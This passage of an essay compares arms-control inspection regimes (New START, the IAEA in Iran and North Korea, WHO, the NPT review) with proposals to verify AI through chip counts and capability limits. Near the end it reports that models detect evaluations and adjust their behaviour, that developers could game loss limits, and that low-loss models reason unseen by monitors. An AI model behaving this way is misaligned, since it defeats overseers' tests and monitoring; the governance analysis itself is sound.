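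American companies not only accepted inspectors but lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. They had a commercial reason, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The US government was more cautious. The 1998 law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member demanded an inspection of a country it suspected of cheating.

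This contrast is also a weak point in Vaynman and Volpe's study. They describe chemical and biological weapons in almost the same terms, as specialised weapons with related civilian technology throughout the economy. Yet they put chemical technology in the narrow group, where inspections are possible, and modern biotechnology in the dead zone. The theory would look less successful if both were in the same group.

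The quantity needed probably explains more of the difference. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, and a plant that makes it buys known ingredients, which inspectors can list and trace. A biologist can grow a dangerous stock from a single vial in days and destroy it just as quickly. In this respect, chemical weapons are more like fissile material, which inspectors can weigh, than like biological weapons.

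### Unstable governments and the timing of treaties

The trade-off may explain which weapons governments limit, but it explains much less about when they limit them. The technology of intermediate-range missiles hardly changed between the failed talks of 1983 and the treaty of 1987. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that domestic political upheaval, such as a new leader or mass protests, creates the opportunity for an agreement. She collected about 225 arms control agreements, the earliest from 1713.

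Vaynman argues that upheaval can lead governments to agreements by changing what they expect of each other. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat has no reason to risk an agreement. If a new leader takes over the rival and the government's estimate falls to 60%, an agreement may be worth trying, provided that inspectors can catch the rival if the old suspicion proves right. Vaynman calls this *risking*. In *hedging*, governments that used to trust each other become less sure and write down rules they had followed informally. They need only light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports.

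Vaynman argues that governments don't need a treaty if they fully trust each other and don't want one if they are certain of being cheated. This differs from the common view that arms control requires trust. Her main case is the missile treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had written memos about Reagan's troubles, including a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's loss of the Senate. Her book also covers India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt.

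Other episodes fit this pattern. The United States and Russia signed a major arms reduction treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, a little over a year after the Soviet Union collapsed. Iran elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, in June 2013 and reached an interim nuclear agreement with six powers that November, although its secret talks with the United States had begun before the election.

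The main difficulty is that upheaval is common. Democracies change leaders every few years, so a researcher can find a recent election or resignation before almost any treaty. Vaynman tries to address this by comparing many agreements statistically instead of relying only on chosen cases. Her explanation of the missile treaty is also hard to separate from a simpler one. Gorbachev may have made agreement possible because he wanted it and worried less about espionage than his generals did, rather than because the Americans were unsure of him.

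The 1963 test ban is a poor fit for Vaynman's claim that upheaval makes agreements more likely on average, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had dealt with each other for more than two years and neither government had just changed hands. The BWC protocol is evidence against it. A new American president took office in January 2001, and within six months his administration had rejected a text that other governments had spent six years negotiating. A single failure does not refute a claim about averages, but it does show that a change of government can end a negotiation as well as start one.

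## What happens when the founding conditions fade

A change of government can end a negotiation or weaken an agreement already in force, and so can the loss of whatever made governments want the agreement. If a condition helped to create an institution, losing that condition should weaken the institution, which gives a second way to test the five explanations.

Looking at what happens after founding conditions fade is a weaker test of whether they were necessary than looking at how institutions began. A condition may be necessary to found an agency but not to keep it open, so an agency that survives the loss doesn't refute the claim that the condition was needed at the start. A collapse supports that claim only if nothing else changed at the same time, and usually something did.

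Four of these cases came to a head by the spring of 2026, and North Korea is an older one.

| Case | What had changed | What had not | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | China's arsenal was growing; Russia would no longer admit American inspectors | Each side could still destroy the other | Expired, with no talks on a successor |
| IAEA in Iran | Sanctions relief had gone; inspections looked dangerous to Iran | Western governments still wanted inspectors there | Recent inspections at one power station only |
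| North Korea | Soviet protection and promised reactors had gone | Inspectors could still expose false accounts | Outside the NPT, with nuclear weapons |
| WHO | Its largest donor had lost interest | Outbreaks still crossed borders | Working with a much smaller staff |
| NPT review | The great powers disagreed about offenders | Nearly all members still wanted few nuclear states | Treaty in force; no agreed review since 2010 |

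### The last limits on American and Russian weapons

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The treaty permitted a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so any treaty limits after 5 February 2026 needed a new agreement.

Inspections ended long before the limits did. The United States and Russia paused visits in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and in August 2022, six months into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to restart them. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, though Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits. According to the news agency UNB, he argued that Russia could not accept American inspections while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat. In December 2022, Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian base for nuclear bombers,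 and Putin accused Western experts of helping. Before the war, Russia had routinely admitted inspectors to such bases.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump called this a good idea, but Washington had still not formally replied when the treaty expired. American officials objected that the old limits covered neither Russia's short-range nuclear weapons nor China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" (RFE/RL, 2026).

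A third nuclear power makes arms limits harder to agree on. If Washington wants an arsenal as large as Russia's and China's combined, and Moscow insists on equality with Washington, both can get what they want only if China has no warheads. When negotiators finished New START in 2010, China had about 240 warheads, few enough to ignore. Breaking Defense (2026) puts China's arsenal at around 600, compared with 5,177 for the United States and 5,459 for Russia, and cites a projection that China could have up to 1,500 by 2035.

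The conclusion depends on the first equation, which is disputable because an arsenal that can survive an attack and strike back may deter two enemies without matching their combined numbers. But Perkovich explains in *No Losers* that American officials feel they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time and, if that fails, defeat both. He adds that supporters of a larger American force have no plausible way to stop Russia and China from responding in kind. He also blames domestic politics, since American politicians now suffer serious political damage at home if they compromise with an adversary.

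Mutual vulnerability, which helps explain the NPT, has hardly changed, but leaders may fear it less. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that each year without the use of a nuclear weapon makes it harder to recover the alarm that followed the Cuban missile crisis. He is not confident that a new scare would help, since a crisis over Ukraine might teach Russia that nuclear threats work. If Weisiger is right, the Cold War treaties depended on a fear of war that the weapons alone do not sustain.

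The limits held for at least a few months after the treaty expired. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Moscow would respect them as long as Washington did. There had been an earlier gap, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* overlooks when it describes this as the first time since 1972 without a treaty cap on long-range weapons. The 1972 agreement on missiles expired in October 1977 and the United States never ratified its successor, but both governments largely kept to agreed numbers until the United States deliberately exceeded them in late 1986.

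Washington and Moscow were still negotiating for most of those nine years but no longer are. In August 2026 Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

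### Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. That morning Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined. Inspectors have not seen the plant. The agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

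The agency also doesn't know what became of Iran's most enriched uranium. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the last estimate, for the day the bombing began, as 440.9 kg. That uranium was enriched to 60%, so it held about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had tracked the stock with measurements, seals and cameras, and they can't rebuild that record from a distance. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

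The value of the exchange to Iran had been falling for years. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while Iran was complying, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025. In the inequality *V* − *W* > *C*, Iran lost much of *V*, the gain from accepting the duty. The bombing also raised *C*, the cost of admitting inspectors, because a report that located the surviving uranium would help anyone who wanted to bomb it.

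Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access. Both positions have some force, because safeguards agreements contain no exemption for bombed plants, but Iran's fear of attack is realistic. Attackers hit its nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Uncertainty about the uranium also gives Iran something to bargain with, and outsiders can't tell how much of its refusal comes from fear and how much from calculation.

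American interest in inspections did not fade here. The United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed for them in November. Powerful sponsors can set up an inspectorate, but its access still depends on the state being inspected. Two months of bombing threats or two decades of sanctions do little to make that state welcome inspectors.

### Detection without enforcement

The IAEA's role is detection, or finding out that a state has broken a rule. It does not handle enforcement, which means punishing the state or making it change course. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses this limit.

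The conditions that led North Korea to join the NPT had gone before the first inspectors arrived. It joined in 1985 under Soviet pressure, in return for a promise of power reactors. By the time its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, its Soviet protector had recognised South Korea and then dissolved, and the reactors had not come.

Samples taken by IAEA inspectors contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, and the agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, calling them military installations. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board declared North Korea in breach and, according to the text the IAEA published, found that the agency could not verify "that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. On 11 May the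 Security Council passed a resolution that asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to an agency history on a United Nations website.

China did not want North Korea to collapse, and the United States feared a war in which North Korean artillery would shell Seoul, so Washington negotiated. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after that test, more than thirteen years after the board's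 report.

Better inspectors would have made little difference. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a breach and the great powers had a 20% chance of acting on it, a cheat would face an 18% chance of punishment. Perfect inspectors would raise this to only 20%, while doubling the chance that the great powers act would raise it to 36%.

Enforcement can also happen without detection. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 although inspectors had found no stockpiles. In Iran, military action ended much of the monitoring that still worked.

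The great powers have since become less willing to act together. By March 2024 Russia was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, and that month it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

### WHO without its largest donor

In January 2025, on the first day of Trump's second term, the United States gave notice that it was leaving WHO, and the departure took effect a year later. The United States had provided roughly a sixth of the organisation's money. American officials said WHO had failed to act on early warnings about Wuhan.

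林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, collects foreign press figures on what followed the US decision to leave WHO. WHO cut its 2026–27 budget by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. It counted 2,371 staff lost through redundancy and departures, about a quarter of the 9,401 it had at the start of 2025. China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of a payment.

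Like the United States, Germany is pulling back as a donor. Its draft budget for 2027 cuts spending on global health and raises spending on defence, according to *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Germany's compulsory dues to WHO still rise slightly. Members had agreed in 2025 to increase those dues by 20%, so WHO lost much of its voluntary funding but kept the smaller part that governments owed. In September 2026 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, denied that the organisation was in crisis and ruled out a new wave of cuts, according to RIA Novosti's *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет* (2026). He had strong reason to reassure the remaining donors, but the worst of the cuts may well be over.

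Epidemics were no less dangerous in 2025 than in 2019, so the condition that changed was the sponsor's interest. Losing that interest damaged WHO but did not threaten its existence.

### The third failed review

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference, held from late April to 22 May, ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three consecutive conferences had never failed before.

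The final dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, saw that there was no consensus and never put the text to the members.

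By then there was little left to adopt, as Viet's draft had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists deletions, including references to a successor to New START, no first use of nuclear weapons and a halt to making fissile material. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. The United States also tried to delete a passage supporting the complete test ban, but most of the other members saved it.

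These details bear on Coe and Vaynman's collusion thesis. The nuclear powers still cooperated to protect their own arsenals, even while accusing one another in public, but they no longer cooperated against states that broke the rules. A paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme was also dropped, apparently because Russia objected, although Russia had voted for sanctions against that programme from 2006 to 2017. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks.

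A failed review conference is weak evidence that the treaty is failing. Only four of the eleven conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, agreed on a full review, and the treaty gained members throughout. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters that the legal obligations remain, but warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their commitments if disarmament stalled. Kimball (2026) writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that members still voice strong support for the treaty but do much less to act on it.

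### Why institutions outlive their causes

The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international rules are hard to negotiate and fairly easy to maintain, so governments may keep using them after the power that sponsored them has declined or lost interest. Governments also have reason to keep an institution because it gives them information they would struggle to collect alone.

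The IAEA fits this pattern well. In 2025, the year it lost track of Iran's uranium, it kept inspecting plants in other countries. But most of its work takes place in countries such as Japan and Canada, where the government has no wish to cheat and gains from showing that. Those inspections are good evidence that the routine is durable, but we can't infer much from them about whether it would hold in a country with something to hide.

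The Pandemic Agreement is a similar case. Governments adopted it with no votes against, four months after the United States announced it would leave the WHO, so an institution can still grow after its largest sponsor leaves. The American absence may even have made the vote easier. But governments have promised very little so far, because the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) is unfinished.

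An institution's size also affects whether it lasts. New START had two parties, and either could let it lapse by doing nothing. WHO has more than 190 members and has survived losing a superpower before. The Soviet Union and its allies began leaving in 1949, complaining of poor service and high costs. WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, so the organisation listed them as inactive members and continued its work. They began to return in the mid-1950s, and in 1958 the Soviet delegate proposed the campaign that eventually eradicated smallpox.

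No state has followed North Korea out of the NPT. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, still counts the NPT among the most widely joined security treaties, even after 16 years of deadlock. Iran is the most likely to leave next. Its members of parliament began preparing a withdrawal bill in June 2025, within days of the first attacks on the country, but in May 2026 its diplomats were in New York, arguing over the wording of the treaty's review.

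## Whether computing power can be counted like fissile material

When the IAEA lost track of Iran's most enriched uranium, it could still say how much there had been, to a tenth of a kilogram, because its inspectors had measured the stock for years. An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need something inspectors could count in a similar way. Most of the detailed proposals rely on *compute*, the computing power that companies use to build and run AI models, and measure it mainly by counting specialised chips.

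### The case for chips

Building a model also takes data and algorithms (the methods of training), but people can easily copy and hide both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed controls, gives the usual reasons for controlling compute instead. Outsiders can detect large projects because they need a lot of electricity and big buildings. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Rules can specify an amount of compute because it can be counted in the arithmetic operations that chips perform.

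The supply chain also looks promising for counting computing power, because a few companies dominate it. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the whole comparison with nuclear weapons. It agrees that the supply chain is concentrated but predicts that the concentration will be temporary.

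A limit on compute would also apply before a dangerous model exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt large training projects. They prefer a compute limit to safety tests partly because it applies this early, and partly because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How many chips a model needs

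A model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is a file of billions of numbers, which are random at first. In *pretraining*, chips use these numbers to predict each next fragment of a huge quantity of text, calculate the error, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. In a second stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the chips adjust the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Thousands of chips share this work and constantly exchange results, so companies usually keep them close together on very fast connections.

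Running a finished model takes the same kind of multiplication as training it, without the adjustments. Each answer needs very little compute, but a popular model gives an enormous number of them, so companies need many chips for this too. A visitor who sees a hall full of chips can't tell whether they are training a model or running one.

The number of chips in a training run is

*N* = *C* / (*s* × *T*)

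where *C* is the total number of operations, *s* the useful operations per second from each chip, and *T* the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that people still use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A large training run gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Suppose a company wants to perform 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.
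2. One chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.
3. Dividing 10²⁷ by that gives about 320,000 chips.

Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. The run would need about 450 megawatts, nearly half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and that much power use would be very hard to hide.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said these included some that advanced the *frontier*, meaning the most capable models anywhere.

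| Operations | Length of run | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 1 year | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |

McCandlish said "most", so the largest models may have taken more. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, the commentator Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model, due to begin pretraining in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. That would require nearly half a million H100s running for 90 days, though newer chips do several times as much work each.

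A company with too few chips can also make up for it by running them for longer. With 8,000 H100s, it could finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in a year, whereas a government with 2 kg of plutonium can't get a bomb by waiting.

Operations also differ in precision. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit ones, and Nesov says Nvidia's new Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster with 8-bit numbers. A treaty that capped operations would have to specify the precision.

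### A minimum that keeps falling

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but the compute needed for a given level of ability falls as programmers find better methods. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how fast. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If a model takes 32,000 chips for 90 days now, an equally good one would later take:

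| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 11,000 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 1,400 | 220 |

Progress has probably sped up since 2023. Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. They wrote their paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Bigger training runs could explain part of the speedup. But McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and he expects AI systems to speed up the search for more.

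Laws that rely on a fixed number of operations therefore go out of date, and experts disagree about whether to raise or lower the thresholds. California and New York set their threshold for strict duties at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union set one at 10²⁵. Anthropic has urged a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, because powerful models can fall below the higher one. Ansari cites an earlier recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶, because developers were using much more compute than before. Both concerns are valid, since the largest runs were growing while the compute needed for any given ability was shrinking.

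Developers can also deliberately stay under a threshold. Ansari lists several ways to do this, including training a small model on a larger one's answers and letting a finished model use more compute on each answer.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, a limit on single runs would miss much of a company's AI development, but a limit on its total number of chips would still slow it down.

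A proposal called Plan A would let developers publish improvements in training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to exploit them. A forum post by backslashN points out that as the number of chips needed falls, unwatched groups become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody has measured.

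### Other differences from plutonium

Chips are more like centrifuges than plutonium, because the same chips can train one model after another. A government that steals a bomb has one bomb, but a trained model is a file, so anyone who gets hold of it can copy it without limit and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Many developers also publish their models, and counting chips doesn't control a model that is already on the internet.

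Nearly all uses of the chips are civilian, so an unexplained stock of them, unlike one of plutonium, might belong to a film studio or a weather service. AI Frontiers adds that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, whereas AI becomes useful gradually. There is no obvious point at which a country has "enough" chips, so any equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity would be a political choice.

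Companies had also installed very large numbers of advanced chips before anybody proposed an international register. A chip agency would therefore have to start by inspecting the world's data centres, whereas the IAEA started with a few research reactors. Old chips matter a little less over time because they wear out and newer ones outperform them, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. But better training methods make old chips more useful for a forbidden project.

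Chips give off no radiation, so border monitors can't detect them. AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. Ansari cites a more favorable assessment, that the controls were "mostly successful" in slowing the spread of the best chips, though some got through by way of third countries.

Smuggling is much easier when fewer chips are needed. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 32,000 chips in such servers weigh more than 500 tonnes. The 1,400 chips that might be enough in three years would fit on one heavy lorry.

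### What inspectors could check

Chips are separate objects, like fuel assemblies in a reactor, so an inspector can count them without measurement error. Operations are more like the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, which has to be measured, with some error. A company with a million H100s performs about 1.3 × 10²⁸ useful operations a year. If its accounts were accurate to 1%, the error would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to hide an entire run of the size Anthropic described.

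Ansari rates each proposed method by how close it is to use.

| Method | What it would reveal | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | No global registry; customs data already show trade flows | Chips sold before it began |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Possible now | Needs many inspectors; shows nothing between visits |
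| Power and heat monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Possible now, roughly | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Possible soon | Relays that fake the signal |
| Workload classifiers | Whether a job is AI training | Tested on ordinary jobs | Nobody has tested them systematically against evasion |
| Meters on chips | How many operations a chip has done | No working prototype | Years from wide use |
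| Replaying training records | Whether a run matched its declaration | Early research | Needs computers that both sides trust |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

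Workload classifiers are programs that use a job's power use and network traffic to predict whether it is AI training. In one test they were right 95% of the time. If a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs, 100 of them secret training runs, a classifier that was 95% accurate on both kinds would flag 95 of the secret runs and 495 innocent jobs. Only about one alarm in six would be real. Accuracy could also be lower in practice, because the people running the test jobs were not trying to fool the classifier.

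*Replaying* is a more thorough check on declared workloads. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records which data it used. An inspector starts from one copy, repeats a short stretch of the training, and checks whether this produces the next copy.

If chips kept reliable records of their own work, inspectors could check a sample of the chips. If a company secretly used 32,000 of its million chips for a forbidden run, examining 72 randomly chosen chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one used in the run, by the formula the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium. If the run needed only 1,400 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 1,600, which is still manageable. This is the best argument that inspectors could police a declared stock of chips, but the method would not detect chips that were never declared.

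But the owner of a chip today can alter any records it keeps. The H100 has counters for its operations, but its engineers put them there for debugging. One proposed design would scatter 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with an allowance of work that runs down until an authority renews it. The circuits would take up less than 1% of the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such meters, and another four years to deploy them widely. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take only about 100 after five and a half years, the low end of that estimate. The meters would then come too late to control copies of today's models, though they might still help to control the frontier models of that time, which could be much larger.

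Someone also has to decide which work counts toward a compute limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, while leaving them free to do safety research. Companies would then have a reason to relabel capabilities work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield accept that their definition will include some harmless projects, because they think missing a harmful one would be worse. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does.

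### Whether counting leads out of the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone is for technologies that a country uses widely and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Hickey (2024), who works at OpenAI, finds in *The GPT Dilemma* that AI models have both traits. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could also help sort battlefield casualties, and businesses and armed forces are adopting AI widely. Hickey thinks the line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw at every stage of development, but that compute is the most promising of a model's ingredients for drawing it.

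Chip counting improves AI's position on the first dimension because it makes the question easier. If a rule limits the size of training runs, a bank's run and an army's run count the same, and inspectors don't need to know what either is for. Nuclear inspectors similarly monitor the plants that make fissile material instead of the workshops that would make bombs.

It is harder to inspect computing power without exposing military secrets. An inspector who only counted chips in a commercial data centre would learn little about a country's tanks or ships. But armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same chips, sometimes in the same buildings, and checks that reveal more about a training run also reveal more about other work on the same machines. The NPT avoided this problem by exempting the nuclear-weapon states, which had the most sensitive secrets, from mandatory inspections. An AI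 agreement could hardly exempt the United States and China, because they train most of the frontier models.

Counting chips probably takes AI out of the dead zone as long as a dangerous model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, because few such places exist. If the number falls to about a thousand, inspectors would have to look into ordinary companies, universities and military bases, which would put AI back in the dead zone.

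### Measuring ability instead

If compute becomes a less and less reliable guide to what a model can do, an agreement could limit ability directly. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested *perplexity* as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier.

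Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each fragment of the text, testers note the probability *p* that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Then

loss = the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

If the model always gives the right fragment a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options. At one quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Lower is better for both. Developers usually measure the loss after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, and call it *pretraining loss*.

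In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict text, so progress in prediction should be tracked. Prediction loss is a single number that developers can measure before reinforcement learning begins, and a model can't get a perfect score on it as it can on an ordinary exam. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. He proposed that companies commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and that each company not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

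In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in return on 4 December. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

It doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ability tests into one scale. 机器之心 reports the figures.

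| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Three successive Claude models had the same loss, 0.279, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. These figures support Kaplan's summary, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". The losses in the table come from OpenAI and the ability scores from Anthropic.

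Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. Under a limit, developers would want their models to look weak. They could make the loss worse by changing the last part of pretraining, or by formatting the training data differently from the test text, without much harm to the finished product. Kaplan argues that it is harder to make a model look weak on tests of the finished model's ability, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

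That argument works less well for models a company keeps to itself, which may be the most worrying ones. Nobody outside compares them with a rival's product, so the company could test them badly. Anthropic's figures include an internal model from November 2026 that scores 186.3, nearly seven points above its best released model.

A finished model can also distort tests of its abilities, a problem that inspectors weighing plutonium don't face. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

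Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. These may be less safe, because a model learns to repeat any behaviour that training rewards by mistake. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, the largest misbehaved least, scoring 2.67 against 3.19 for the smallest. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary. The largest model also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested, which could explain its better score. Against Kaplan's objection, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

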